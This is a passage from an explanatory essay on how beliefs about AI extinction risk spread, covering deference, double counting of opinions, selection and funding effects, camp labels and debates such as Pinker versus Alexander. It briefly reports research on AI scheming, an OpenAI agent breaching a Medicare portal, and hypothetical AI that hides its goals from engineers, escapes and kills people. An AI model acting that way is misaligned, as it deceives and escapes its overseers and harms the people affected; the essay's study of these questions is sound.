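Peers could matter because they have information. A skeptic may think that careful forecasters would become worried only after seeing something alarming, and so treat their worry as evidence that there is something to worry about. Peers could also matter because of social pressure, since being the only person in a group who disagrees is uncomfortable and sometimes bad for a career. Rosenberg and colleagues think information is the more likely explanation, but they leave separating the two to future research.

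Their guess is slightly more plausible because participants seem to have treated each question as a clue to what the world of 2030 would be like, so a change of mind among superforecasters would suggest to them that something had happened. A better test would show participants whatever had persuaded their peers. Someone who has already studied the evidence should learn less from hearing that others found it convincing. Social pressure would still affect them, probably more so if the others could see their answer.

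### Borrowed views

Deference means adopting a view because trusted people hold it rather than because of one's own assessment. Everyone does this on most subjects. Effective altruists and rationalists have argued for years about how much deference is healthy, and AI risk is one of their main examples.

Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, defends an extreme form of the conciliatory view, in which a person's own opinion counts for no more than any other equally good judge's. In practice, that means finding the relevant experts and believing them if they agree. If they disagree, nobody should be confident of any answer, including people who have studied the subject for months and feel sure.

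It is hard for someone who wants to defer to experts on AI to decide who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether vastly more powerful explosives are coming. Experts on explosives would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Similarly, AI researchers, superforecasters and concerned specialists give such different estimates of the risk that the person's answer depends mostly on whom they choose to trust.

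When Neel Nanda entered AI safety, people told him to form an "inside view", a chain of reasoning of his own that did not depend on trusting anyone. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), he writes that he found this so stressful that he almost gave up. He had become interested for fairly thin reasons, such as that something smarter than people sounds scary, and he did three internships before he had clear opinions. He then joined Anthropic, where he made it a priority to absorb how his mentor, Chris Olah, thought about research. Even after he could explain in some detail how a neural network might acquire dangerous goals, he still took it on trust that human-level AI would arrive at all.

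Nanda doubts that thinking for himself gets him closer to the truth, since he can easily find smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer. He does it mainly because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and because good research requires a point of view. Suppose ten good researchers all believe different things. Nanda thinks he should give each of them a 10% chance of being right, but that he will get more done if he picks one and fully adopts that person's outlook. This seems sensible for a researcher, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how confident researchers are, because if everyone did it, they would all sound convinced of views they privately thought were probably wrong.

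He also suggests asking whether the experts would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians can find out when a proof fails, so he defers to them more readily than to moral philosophers. By that standard, nobody has earned much deference on extinction, although forecasters with a good record on AI progress have earned some on what AI will be able to do next year.

Buck Shlegeris is unusually frank about deferring to others. Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, quotes him as saying that he had mostly not worked out for himself which problems matter most. He had "made friends with people whose cause prioritization I trust" and let them convince him. He thinks people should keep track of what they have borrowed from others and which steps in their arguments they haven't justified. He compares these gaps to the word "sorry" in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which users can write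 in place of a step they haven't proved yet so that they can continue with the rest. Shlegeris accepted the case for AI safety as soon as he heard it. He still accepts the conclusion, but he later noticed that the argument skipped steps, such as whether AI might gain power gradually enough for people to respond.

A person who knows they accept one step of an argument on Nick Bostrom's word also knows what kind of news should change their mind. Skeptics take steps on trust too. Someone who is calm about AI because Yann LeCun says language models will never reach human-level intelligence is taking that claim on trust, unless they can explain why he is right.

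Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, distinguishes two estimates that people often confuse. An independent impression is what a person would believe if they ignored the fact that others disagree, though they may still use the others' reasons. An all-things-considered belief takes the disagreement into account. *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Lewis draws the same distinction. Lewis shows why it matters which estimate people report. Suppose three people's own readings of the evidence are 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. If the second person has already averaged with the first and reports 60%, the third person will calculate an average of 60%, because the first person's opinion has been counted one and a half times.

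The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who believes the experts are probably right but to whom the opposite still seems true. It argues that keeping that inclination can make a group of inquirers more accurate. People who announce a p(doom) seldom say whether it is their own impression or a belief that also takes other people's views into account, so anyone who averages these figures is probably counting some opinions more than once.

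### Five endorsements from one source

The effect of double counting can be very large. Suppose someone's credence in an AI catastrophe is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Five people they respect then say they are worried, and each endorsement, taken alone, would double the odds. If the five reached their views independently, the new odds are

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 19, or about 63%

If four of the five are worried only because they trust the fifth, the listener has one independent endorsement, and the odds are 2 to 19, a probability of 9.5%. The listener hears the same five sentences as when all five judged independently. If the four also did a little checking of their own, worth a likelihood ratio of 1.2 per person, the probability is about 18%.

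Reassurance works the same way. Five independent skeptics who each halve the odds would lower the listener's estimate from 5% to 0.16%, but if all five are repeating one good rebuttal, the estimate should fall only to 2.6%.

Such a chain can form without anyone being foolish or dishonest. In Nanda's example, it starts when he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob, who has doubts about Alice alone, is impressed that two people believe it. Charlie then sees three people who believe it, though only Alice has looked at the evidence.

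Large numbers of people are less help than they seem for the same reason. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is typically ten times as accurate as a single guess, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people are worth 100 / 50.5, or about two.

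Nobody has measured how closely people's views on AI risk correlate with those of the people around them, but some insiders suspect the correlation is high. *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* describes its student author's opinions about alignment research as "entirely copied from a specific Berkeley bubble". The student also suspects that everyone in effective altruism assumes somebody else has checked the big assumptions, including the staff of Open Philanthropy, who might assume that Holden Karnofsky has. Karnofsky once assumed that computer scientists had a rebuttal to the case for AI risk that they weren't bothering to publish, which would be the same mistake on the other side of the argument.

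A person who works on biological risks replied that people at Open Philanthropy do say they could be completely wrong about large strategic questions. After thinking for dozens of hours about some of those questions in biosecurity, this person had only "working hypotheses". This candor is reassuring, but the reply partly confirms the student's suspicion that the answers are less settled than newcomers think.

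*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI will play out and what could go wrong. The interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on important questions than outsiders may realize. This is evidence that these experts don't simply copy each other. But many of them did hold the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, and people who disagree about strategy may still have gotten their central worry from the same few books.

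Thinking independently may also be in a person's own interest. Another commenter on the student's essay had been simulating how people defer to one another. They tentatively suggested that when a group defers heavily and nobody is sure what it collectively thinks, even someone who cares only about being right does better by deferring less. In less extreme groups, the best policy was to share one's own impression but defer when making decisions. The simulations did not include experts or people with an agenda, so they leave out much of the AI debate.

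### Who joins and who leaves

People who share their colleagues' views on AI risk may have held those views before they met. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity has a strong reason to work on preventing it, while someone who thinks the idea is bad science fiction will do something else and probably stop reading about it.

This makes it hard to interpret any link between knowledge and concern, such as Field's finding that the least worried AI researchers knew the least about AI safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 students already worry about AI. Half of the worried students go on to study AI safety, and so do 2% of the rest, so 50 worried students and 18 unworried ones learn the arguments. About 74% of the students who know the arguments are then worried, compared with about 5% of the other 932. The arguments changed nobody's mind in this example, but an observer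 might conclude from these percentages that they are extremely persuasive.

One reply to the student's essay compares AI risk to cryptocurrency. People who work in crypto have thought about it far more than most, but the commenter wouldn't defer to them about its value, because people who thought crypto was worthless went elsewhere. The commenter would rather ask smart, ethical people who had been bribed to study crypto regardless of their opinion of it.

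The adversarial collaboration came fairly close to that for AI. Its organizers paid skeptics by the hour to study the case for concern, and the skeptics hardly changed their views. This is some evidence that specialists' concern depends a good deal on who becomes a specialist, though these skeptics had already resisted persuasion once.

Organizations can also make themselves more uniform for reasons other than suppressing dissent. In *casebash's Shortform*, a series of posts on an effective altruism forum, casebash called it very damaging to trust that three people had left a forecasting organization to profit from the AI boom. Casebash saw value in hiring people with varied opinions, as a check on bias, but thought organizations needed to hire more carefully. An organization that followed this advice by avoiding applicants less worried about AI risk would protect its mission, but agreement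 among its staff would be weaker evidence that they are right.

Selection also affects the companies that build AI, which one would expect to attract people who think AI will go well. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, an older forum post, infers from the companies' full-speed research that they think the risk is much lower than safety researchers do. That inference looks weak now that so many of their employees have publicly warned about losing control of AI. Some worried people join because they expect someone to build the technology anyway and want it to be someone careful. Others quit, as Coxon did, and each time a worried person leaves, the average level of concern among the remaining staff falls slightly, even though nobody has changed their mind.

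Selection can't be the whole explanation, since Nanda, by his account, joined with a vague worry and got most of his detailed reasons from the people he worked with. Researchers could measure how much influence other people have by following applicants to a training program. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that MATS, which matches newcomers to AI safety with mentors, is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Applicants who just got in and those who just missed out were presumably about equally interested. If those who got in were much more worried two years later, the program or the jobs it led to would be the likely cause.

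### Forums, fellowships and funders

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They call it an epistemic community, a group with clear shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums. The student chooses a career to reduce AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. At some point the student realizes that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI.

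To explain how this happens, Ahmed and colleagues analyzed four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A forum post that argues for concern can also persuade a reader to change careers, and a few years later that reader may be writing posts or judging a prize. Money speeds this up. In 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many such projects. His exchange then went bankrupt, but the community continued without the fund.

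The study is more useful for describing the AI safety community than for explaining anyone's beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, including the researchers and activists who focus on AI's present harms, so they can't show that AI safety is unusual. Cancer research also has fellowships, favored funders and texts that everyone has read. Describing institutions also doesn't show whether the community changed people's views or attracted people who already held them. That would require knowing what people thought before they joined. One LessWrong reader complained that they couldn't find the main takeaway in the paper's opening. This doesn't refute the study, but it is fair to ask what the study implies about whether the community is right.

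The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. In a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explains, according to the episode's description, that the field is sustained by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency". Critics of AI safety also have shared values and journals, and they cite one another. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* relies on Ahmed and colleagues for its account of the field's culture, so counting the two as independent criticisms would be double counting.

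Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports that many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends and partners who work in the same office or at a leading AI company. It also says that people who want to join the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists, must win the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research group, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

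These habits have a practical explanation. Academics ignored the subject for years, so the few people who cared about it mostly relied on each other. They also think they have little time, and journals are slow. But Transformer warns that groupthink can pass for truth in such a setting. It quotes researchers who fear that people studying scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, may read too much into ambiguous behavior. Most of the papers that report such behavior come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics take the danger seriously and want better experiments.

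### Money on every side

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the most prominent funder of this work. Transformer reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though Transformer has published an article critical of the field.

Funding clearly affects what people study. When mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, became fashionable, two academics explained its appeal partly by writing, "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." It is harder to show that money affects how likely people think extinction is. A young researcher who is worried can find fellowships and jobs that a skeptic has little reason to apply for. One commenter on *Independent impressions* advised people to go along with the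 prevailing view in career decisions if that was where the jobs were. But funders also look for people who already agree with them, so the concern among people they fund could be another case of selection.

Critics of the AI companies suspect them of profiting from fear. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He says Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that the supposed danger adds to the myth. He is dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

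Ball also writes that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he isn't simply accusing them of lying. Evidence that Coxon was sincere doesn't count against Ball's argument, because people can sincerely hold a belief that flatters them.

The history fits his claim less well. Émile Torres, a philosopher who is at least as hostile to the worried camp, argues nearly the reverse in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), saying that people who feared AI helped to create the industry. Yudkowsky cofounded a conference, the Singularity Summit, with the investor Peter Thiel and others in 2006. Two future founders of DeepMind spoke there in 2010, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, then went to Thiel's house and got $1.85 million to start the company. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger, invested in DeepMind and later led a $124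 million funding round for Anthropic. On this account the fear came before most of the money, though companies can still profit by repeating a story they did not invent.

Optimists have money at stake too, and much more of it. By mid-2024, according to Salon, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Investors and employees with shares would lose a great deal if governments stopped companies from developing more powerful systems, so they have a reason to think the case for stopping is weak. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. That is one person's account, and it concerns what the company published rather than what its staff believed. It also shows why the theory that companies profit from fear is incomplete, since a company may like the public to think its technology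 is immensely powerful and still not want its own researchers to document the faults.

A motive can show that someone's word is weak evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is very dangerous. An expert says that it is, and the listener treats this as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and moves to 9.5%. The listener then learns that the expert's salary depends on saying so, and that the expert would have said it whether or not it was true. The ratio is now 1, so the listener should go back to 5%, but no lower, because the expert's statement isn't evidence against the claim either. Likewise, an investor's financial stake is a reason to ignore the investor's reassurance, but not to become more worried than before hearing it.

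Unlike testimony, an argument has steps that a listener can check without trusting the speaker. But money can still distort the debate by affecting which arguments people produce. The student who worried about the Berkeley bubble noticed that effective altruists spend far more time building the case for their views than outsiders spend refuting it. A reader would then find more good arguments for concern than against it, even if every argument were honest and the risk were small. AI companies can create the opposite imbalance if they publish good news more readily than bad.

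## How did the dispute turn into opposing camps?

Estimates of AI risk range from almost 0% to almost 100%, with many people in between, but the public argument now sounds like one between two opposing camps. Many of the camps' names and grievances date from 2023.

On March 22 of that year, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that six months was far too little, and that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the first letter, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These people wanted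 very different things, but someone new to the subject that spring could easily have missed the differences.

Their opponents already had a name, effective accelerationism or e/acc, which was a play on effective altruism. The movement had started on Twitter in 2022. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths AI could have prevented, and he called this a form of murder. Each side could now accuse the other of risking lives, and it is hard to discuss probabilities calmly with people you think are causing deaths.

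Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Two months later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", and argued against the book instead. The three work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. The book was a reasonable choice because it was the best-known statement of the case, but refuting the view that doom is nearly certain does little to refute the view that it has a 10% chance.

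The dispute had also reached the government. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would hurt start-ups. In September 2026 a Pentagon official dismissed the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. By then the public had begun to divide too, with liberals more worried than conservatives about extinction.

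### Present harms and future ones

AI ethics researchers, who study the harm that existing systems do, might have been allies of the people who wanted a pause. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper warning about the dangers of ever larger language models, including the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Gebru's job at Google ended in a dispute over the paper. The 2023 pause letter cited the paper in support, but the four researchers published a statement against the letter. They thought it focused on imaginary powerful minds and overlooked what companies were already doing to people.

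Both groups wanted to restrain AI companies, so their dispute was partly about whom to blame. AI developers can appear as worried experts who need help if the danger is AI escaping their control, but they are to blame if the danger is that their companies exploit workers and sell biased products.

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He first admits that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. Calling the worry a distraction depends on that premise, so someone who sees even a 5% chance that he is wrong about it has a reason to spend some time on the problem.

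The complaint has also spread to people who worry about computer security. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as proof that the real danger is mundane, and he thinks the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. Someone concerned about existential risk could describe the same breach as an early case of an AI system getting out of control. The two would disagree about what the breach means for the future, but both would want OpenAI to contain its agents better.

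### What "doomer" and "accelerationist" leave out

It is mainly critics who use the word "doomer", as in the title of Lehmann's interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026). People given the label often reject it or apply it to someone more pessimistic. For example, according to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander gave the higher figure in a post called *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*.

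The label "doomer" covers credences as far apart as 10% and 99%. Measured by the evidence needed to change someone's view, a person at 10% is far closer to a skeptic at 1% than to a fellow "doomer" at 99%. Moving from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 99% (99 to 1) takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891, while moving from 10% to 1% (1 to 99) takes a ratio of 11 in the other direction.

If seeing a 10% risk is enough to qualify, the word also covers about half the field. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, though few of them can want what Yudkowsky wants.

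One reader of the essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objected to the idea of "a singular AI doomer movement" with a single plan. The reader said that more and more people were noticing what AI progress might lead to and naturally reacting in different ways.

"Accelerationist" does the same to optimists. People use it for those who would be happy to see machines replace humanity, for investors who oppose a particular state law, and for doctors who want new drugs sooner. The forum participant who wanted AIs to have property rights would probably get the label too. Readers can't tell much from the label about how likely any of these people thinks a catastrophe is. Some companies get both labels. People who want AI developed faster call Anthropic's staff doomers, while people who want it stopped call them reckless accelerationists.

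### Do the camps push people apart?

Group polarization is the tendency of people who lean the same way to lean further that way after talking to one another. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students, who on average already liked President de Gaulle, liked him more after discussing him in small groups. Their opinion of Americans, which was already rather poor, also got worse after discussion. Members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor, and they may want to seem at least as committed as everyone else.

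The dispute over AI shows hints of group polarization. Most of the audience at Soares's Harvard talk were already concerned about extinction, and their estimates of the risk still rose on average. But they had just heard a persuasive author, so ordinary persuasion explains the rise just as well. In the adversarial collaboration, where people talked to the other side instead, the gap narrowed slightly. That is compatible with group polarization, which is about discussion among people who agree, but it doesn't show that such discussion had driven the two groups apart.

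People also tend to think the other side is more extreme than it is. In a 2019 survey by the research group More in Common, Democrats and Republicans each estimated that almost twice as many of their opponents held extreme views as actually did.

Even a fair-minded person could make this mistake if they learn about a camp from its loudest members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 concerned people put the risk at 95% and the other 90 put it at 15%. The average for all 100 is 23%. If the ten post about it ten times as often as the rest, they write more than half of the posts, and a reader who averages the posts will think the typical concerned person puts the risk at 57%.

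The best evidence of such a mistake in this dispute comes from a July 2025 workshop at CSET, the Georgetown center where Lohn works. People with opposite expectations about AI spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, write that "we were all quite surprised when the effort failed". These specialists had read each other's work, so people who know the other camp only from social media could misjudge it by much more. But the participants were a handful of people who had agreed to meet, and they still disagreed wildly about the longer term. And in the adversarial collaboration, each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. A direct test would be to ask concerned people and skeptics to guess each other's estimates, then compare the guesses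 with the real ones.

### A vote in Toronto

On June 22, 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as their opponents. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, but 92% said they might change their minds.

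The organizers' page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), reports a three-point swing against the motion, which the organizers count as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. That would still leave about 64% in favor, though another account says support fell to 61%. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote by email, and it is unclear how many did.

In June 2023, Munk Debates also promoted an article by saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But that figure was the swing, which is the net change in the vote, not the share of people who changed their minds. If 15% had gone from yes to no and 12% from no to yes, 27% would have changed their minds and the swing would still be three points.

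Counting the swing also favors whichever side starts with fewer votes. If the speakers persuaded nobody but one person in ten answered differently the second time, the yes side would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, a net loss of 3.4. The actual swing was about that size, so it is hardly evidence that LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments, or even that anyone in the hall responded to an argument.

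The motion was also vague because it set no probability. Tegmark thought the risk was high enough to worry about, above 10%, and LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping people out. Someone who put the risk from AI at 2% could honestly have voted either way.

The two-team format also hid a disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell, who were teammates. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually, although important elements were still missing, and he thought people would build them to be docile. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already happening. LeCun was closer to Bengio than to Mitchell on how capable AI would become. The audience couldn't vote for one teammate's case and against the other's.

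### Pinker and Alexander

On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker had been skeptical of AI doom at least since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander had coauthored AI 2027, an April 2025 forecast with two endings. In one of them, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

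Pinker refused, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 26, 2026) he called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they force a complicated question into two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that much depends on who buys tickets. He had taken part in only one, a Munk Debate in 2015. His side won, but Malcolm Gladwell opened the debate by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker agreed with Alexander that bets are useful, but thought people should bet on predictions that someone can check rather than on who sways an audience, and the Toronto vote supports him on this.

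He also apologized for any unintended offense, praised Alexander's integrity, and said they agreed on almost everything. But he still called most of the doomers' scenarios preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

Alexander answered on October 6 with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), in which he admitted that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable", and that it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words to him on a stage and watch him squirm. He had accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that people fear AI because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

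The two men were arguing about whether AI could end humanity and also about whether Pinker had been fair to people who think it could. On the second question, Pinker replied, correctly, that attacking an idea isn't attacking a person. But a remark about someone's lifestyle isn't about an idea, so his defense works only if he never made or spread such remarks, and they disagreed about whether he had.

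On AI itself, they first argued about what intelligence is. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Because such a system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, he said, nobody should extrapolate from mice to people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point these systems will exceed human intelligence. His argument did not rely on a more philosophical account of intelligence. He agreed that improvement will level off eventually but saw no reason to expect it to stop just below human level.

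Pinker and Alexander could both be right about this. A machine could be far better than people at nearly everything and still have to run experiments. It also wouldn't need to know everything to be dangerous. Pinker was attacking omniscience, which Alexander's argument didn't require. Alexander's reply on this point was about how capable AI will get, which doesn't settle whether a very capable AI would harm anyone.

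Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record and reported that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker had doubted that AI would get much better. The 2022 examples included a model that couldn't count trophies on a table. Four years later, an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. These misses are a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of AI's abilities, but a weaker reason to discount his doubts about whether it would want to kill people, just as the 2022 tournament's surprises about test scores were little evidence about control.

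Pinker's essay of November 23 disputed the probability of extinction. Pinker argues that to kill everyone, a superhuman AI would have to exist, acquire the goal of killing everyone, hide this from its engineers and escape, get the physical means to reach more than eight billion people, overcome all their defenses, and carry out the plan without a serious mistake. For extinction to have a 30% chance, six equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 82%, because 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.3.

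The arithmetic is correct, and it shows what an estimate of 30% commits a person to. But the links aren't independent, and an average of 82% can hide very different beliefs. Someone might give the first three links 90%, 50% and 80%, then give each of the last three 95%, because an AI clever enough to fool its makers and escape would probably manage the rest. That comes to 31%. Concerned people also describe ways for everyone to die that skip the second link, such as an AI's factories heating the planet until nobody can live on it. A person who gives every link 50% ends up at 1.6%, which some of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration would have called a high risk.

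The essay also makes it easy to confuse two of the forecast's dates. Right after discussing the chance of extinction, Pinker wrote that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was "about six weeks from now". The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for very powerful AI to arrive, but in the scenario he had just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030. Within months of publishing, three of the forecasters had also moved their median dates for very powerful AI two to four years later, to 2030, 2033 and 2035.

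In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker the win by two and a half points to one. Her serious complaint is that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about. In her reading, both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. They may agree less than this suggests, because she also reports that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research falls short.

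In writing, both men could explain themselves and make concessions, which they had little room to do on stage in Toronto. But they conceded points only about manners and method, and their positions were no closer in November than in September. There was no before-and-after vote to show whether the exchange changed readers' minds.

### Looking for common ground

In April 2025, the same month AI 2027 came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published its counterpart, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they predict that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In *Live Debate*, MacKenzie announced an online debate for that May between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters. The workshop at CSET followed. In November 2025 both groups signed the joint statement on common ground, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini had talked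 to each of them and written a first draft.

They listed eleven points of agreement, and most of them have a limit.

| Subject | What both groups accept | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | AI could soon match experts on most existing tests | How much this reveals about doing real jobs |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |
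| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI research by AI would lead to an explosion of ability |
| Importance | At least as big a deal as the internet | Whether something far bigger follows soon after |

They also agree that current AI systems should not run critical infrastructure or make government decisions on their own, that independent auditors should check the companies, and that whistleblowers need more protection. A government could act on these points without deciding who is right about 2040.

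Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, nothing will be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and how it will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

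Some of the agreement comes from careful wording. Both groups say it is "possible" that AI will soon beat experts on the tests, which people can sign whether they put the chance at 5% or 90%. The statement also includes no estimate of the risk of extinction, which the camps disagree about most.

Agreement between opponents also doesn't make a forecast right. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science by itself. The Navier-Stokes solution that Alexander mentions came less than a year after that forecast. The groups may not have counted mathematics as science, but it is hard to believe that either expected this.

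A few months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) why a compromise was so hard to find. They see the two positions as worldviews, each with its own vocabulary and idea of what counts as evidence. For example, the AI 2027 forecasters kept asking them for a detailed scenario of 2035 or 2045 and thought it a weakness that they had none. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are useful only to someone who already expects superintelligence. They warn that mixing parts of both views could produce a position that contradicts itself. They also say that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about their whole view rather than slightly off.

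Alexander had also written a long response to their essay. They appreciated the effort but felt that it mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer it point by point because they would probably talk past him too. They preferred moderated conversations and had held eight to ten in a year. In these, both sides can ask stupid questions in private and edit the transcript before anyone else sees it, which avoids most of what Pinker disliked about debates.

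Other attempts to find common ground still start from two camps. The RAND report *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarized arguments into practical plans for keeping people in control of their lives and major powers from fighting. Fudan University's summary of the report describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't fit in either.

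A reader of the joint statement asked what each side could observe in the next two or three years that would most change its mind. The two groups said they were still working on measures that could distinguish the futures they expect. Test scores can't settle the question for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expect slow change even if AI keeps improving quickly. They had therefore been puzzled when people disappointed by GPT-5 warmed to their essay, and they said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against them either. Rapid change in how businesses and governments work could count against their view, but the two sides disagree even about how fast that is happening now.

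## Are people worried about AI extinction in a cult?

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen placed people who fear AI in a Californian tradition of cults that includes the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. He wrote that their movement had attracted industry experts and wealthy donors and developed a "full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs", as Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* reports.

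People who call worry about AI extinction a cult can mean different things. Some mean that the fear resembles a religious story about the end of the world. Others mean a few rationalist groups that became abusive, and in one case violent. Still others mean that worried people in general keep their belief because a group controls what they hear and punishes doubt. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a belief that sounds like the Book of Revelation could still spread through ordinary argument, and an abusive group could form around a true belief.

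### The resemblance to religion

In his work on what he called "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared twentieth-century popular books on robotics and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The ancient writers felt alienated from their world and expected God to end history, create a new world and resurrect people in glorified bodies. Geraci found much the same pattern in the popular books, except that evolution replaced God, and people would upload their minds into machines and enjoy a virtual paradise.

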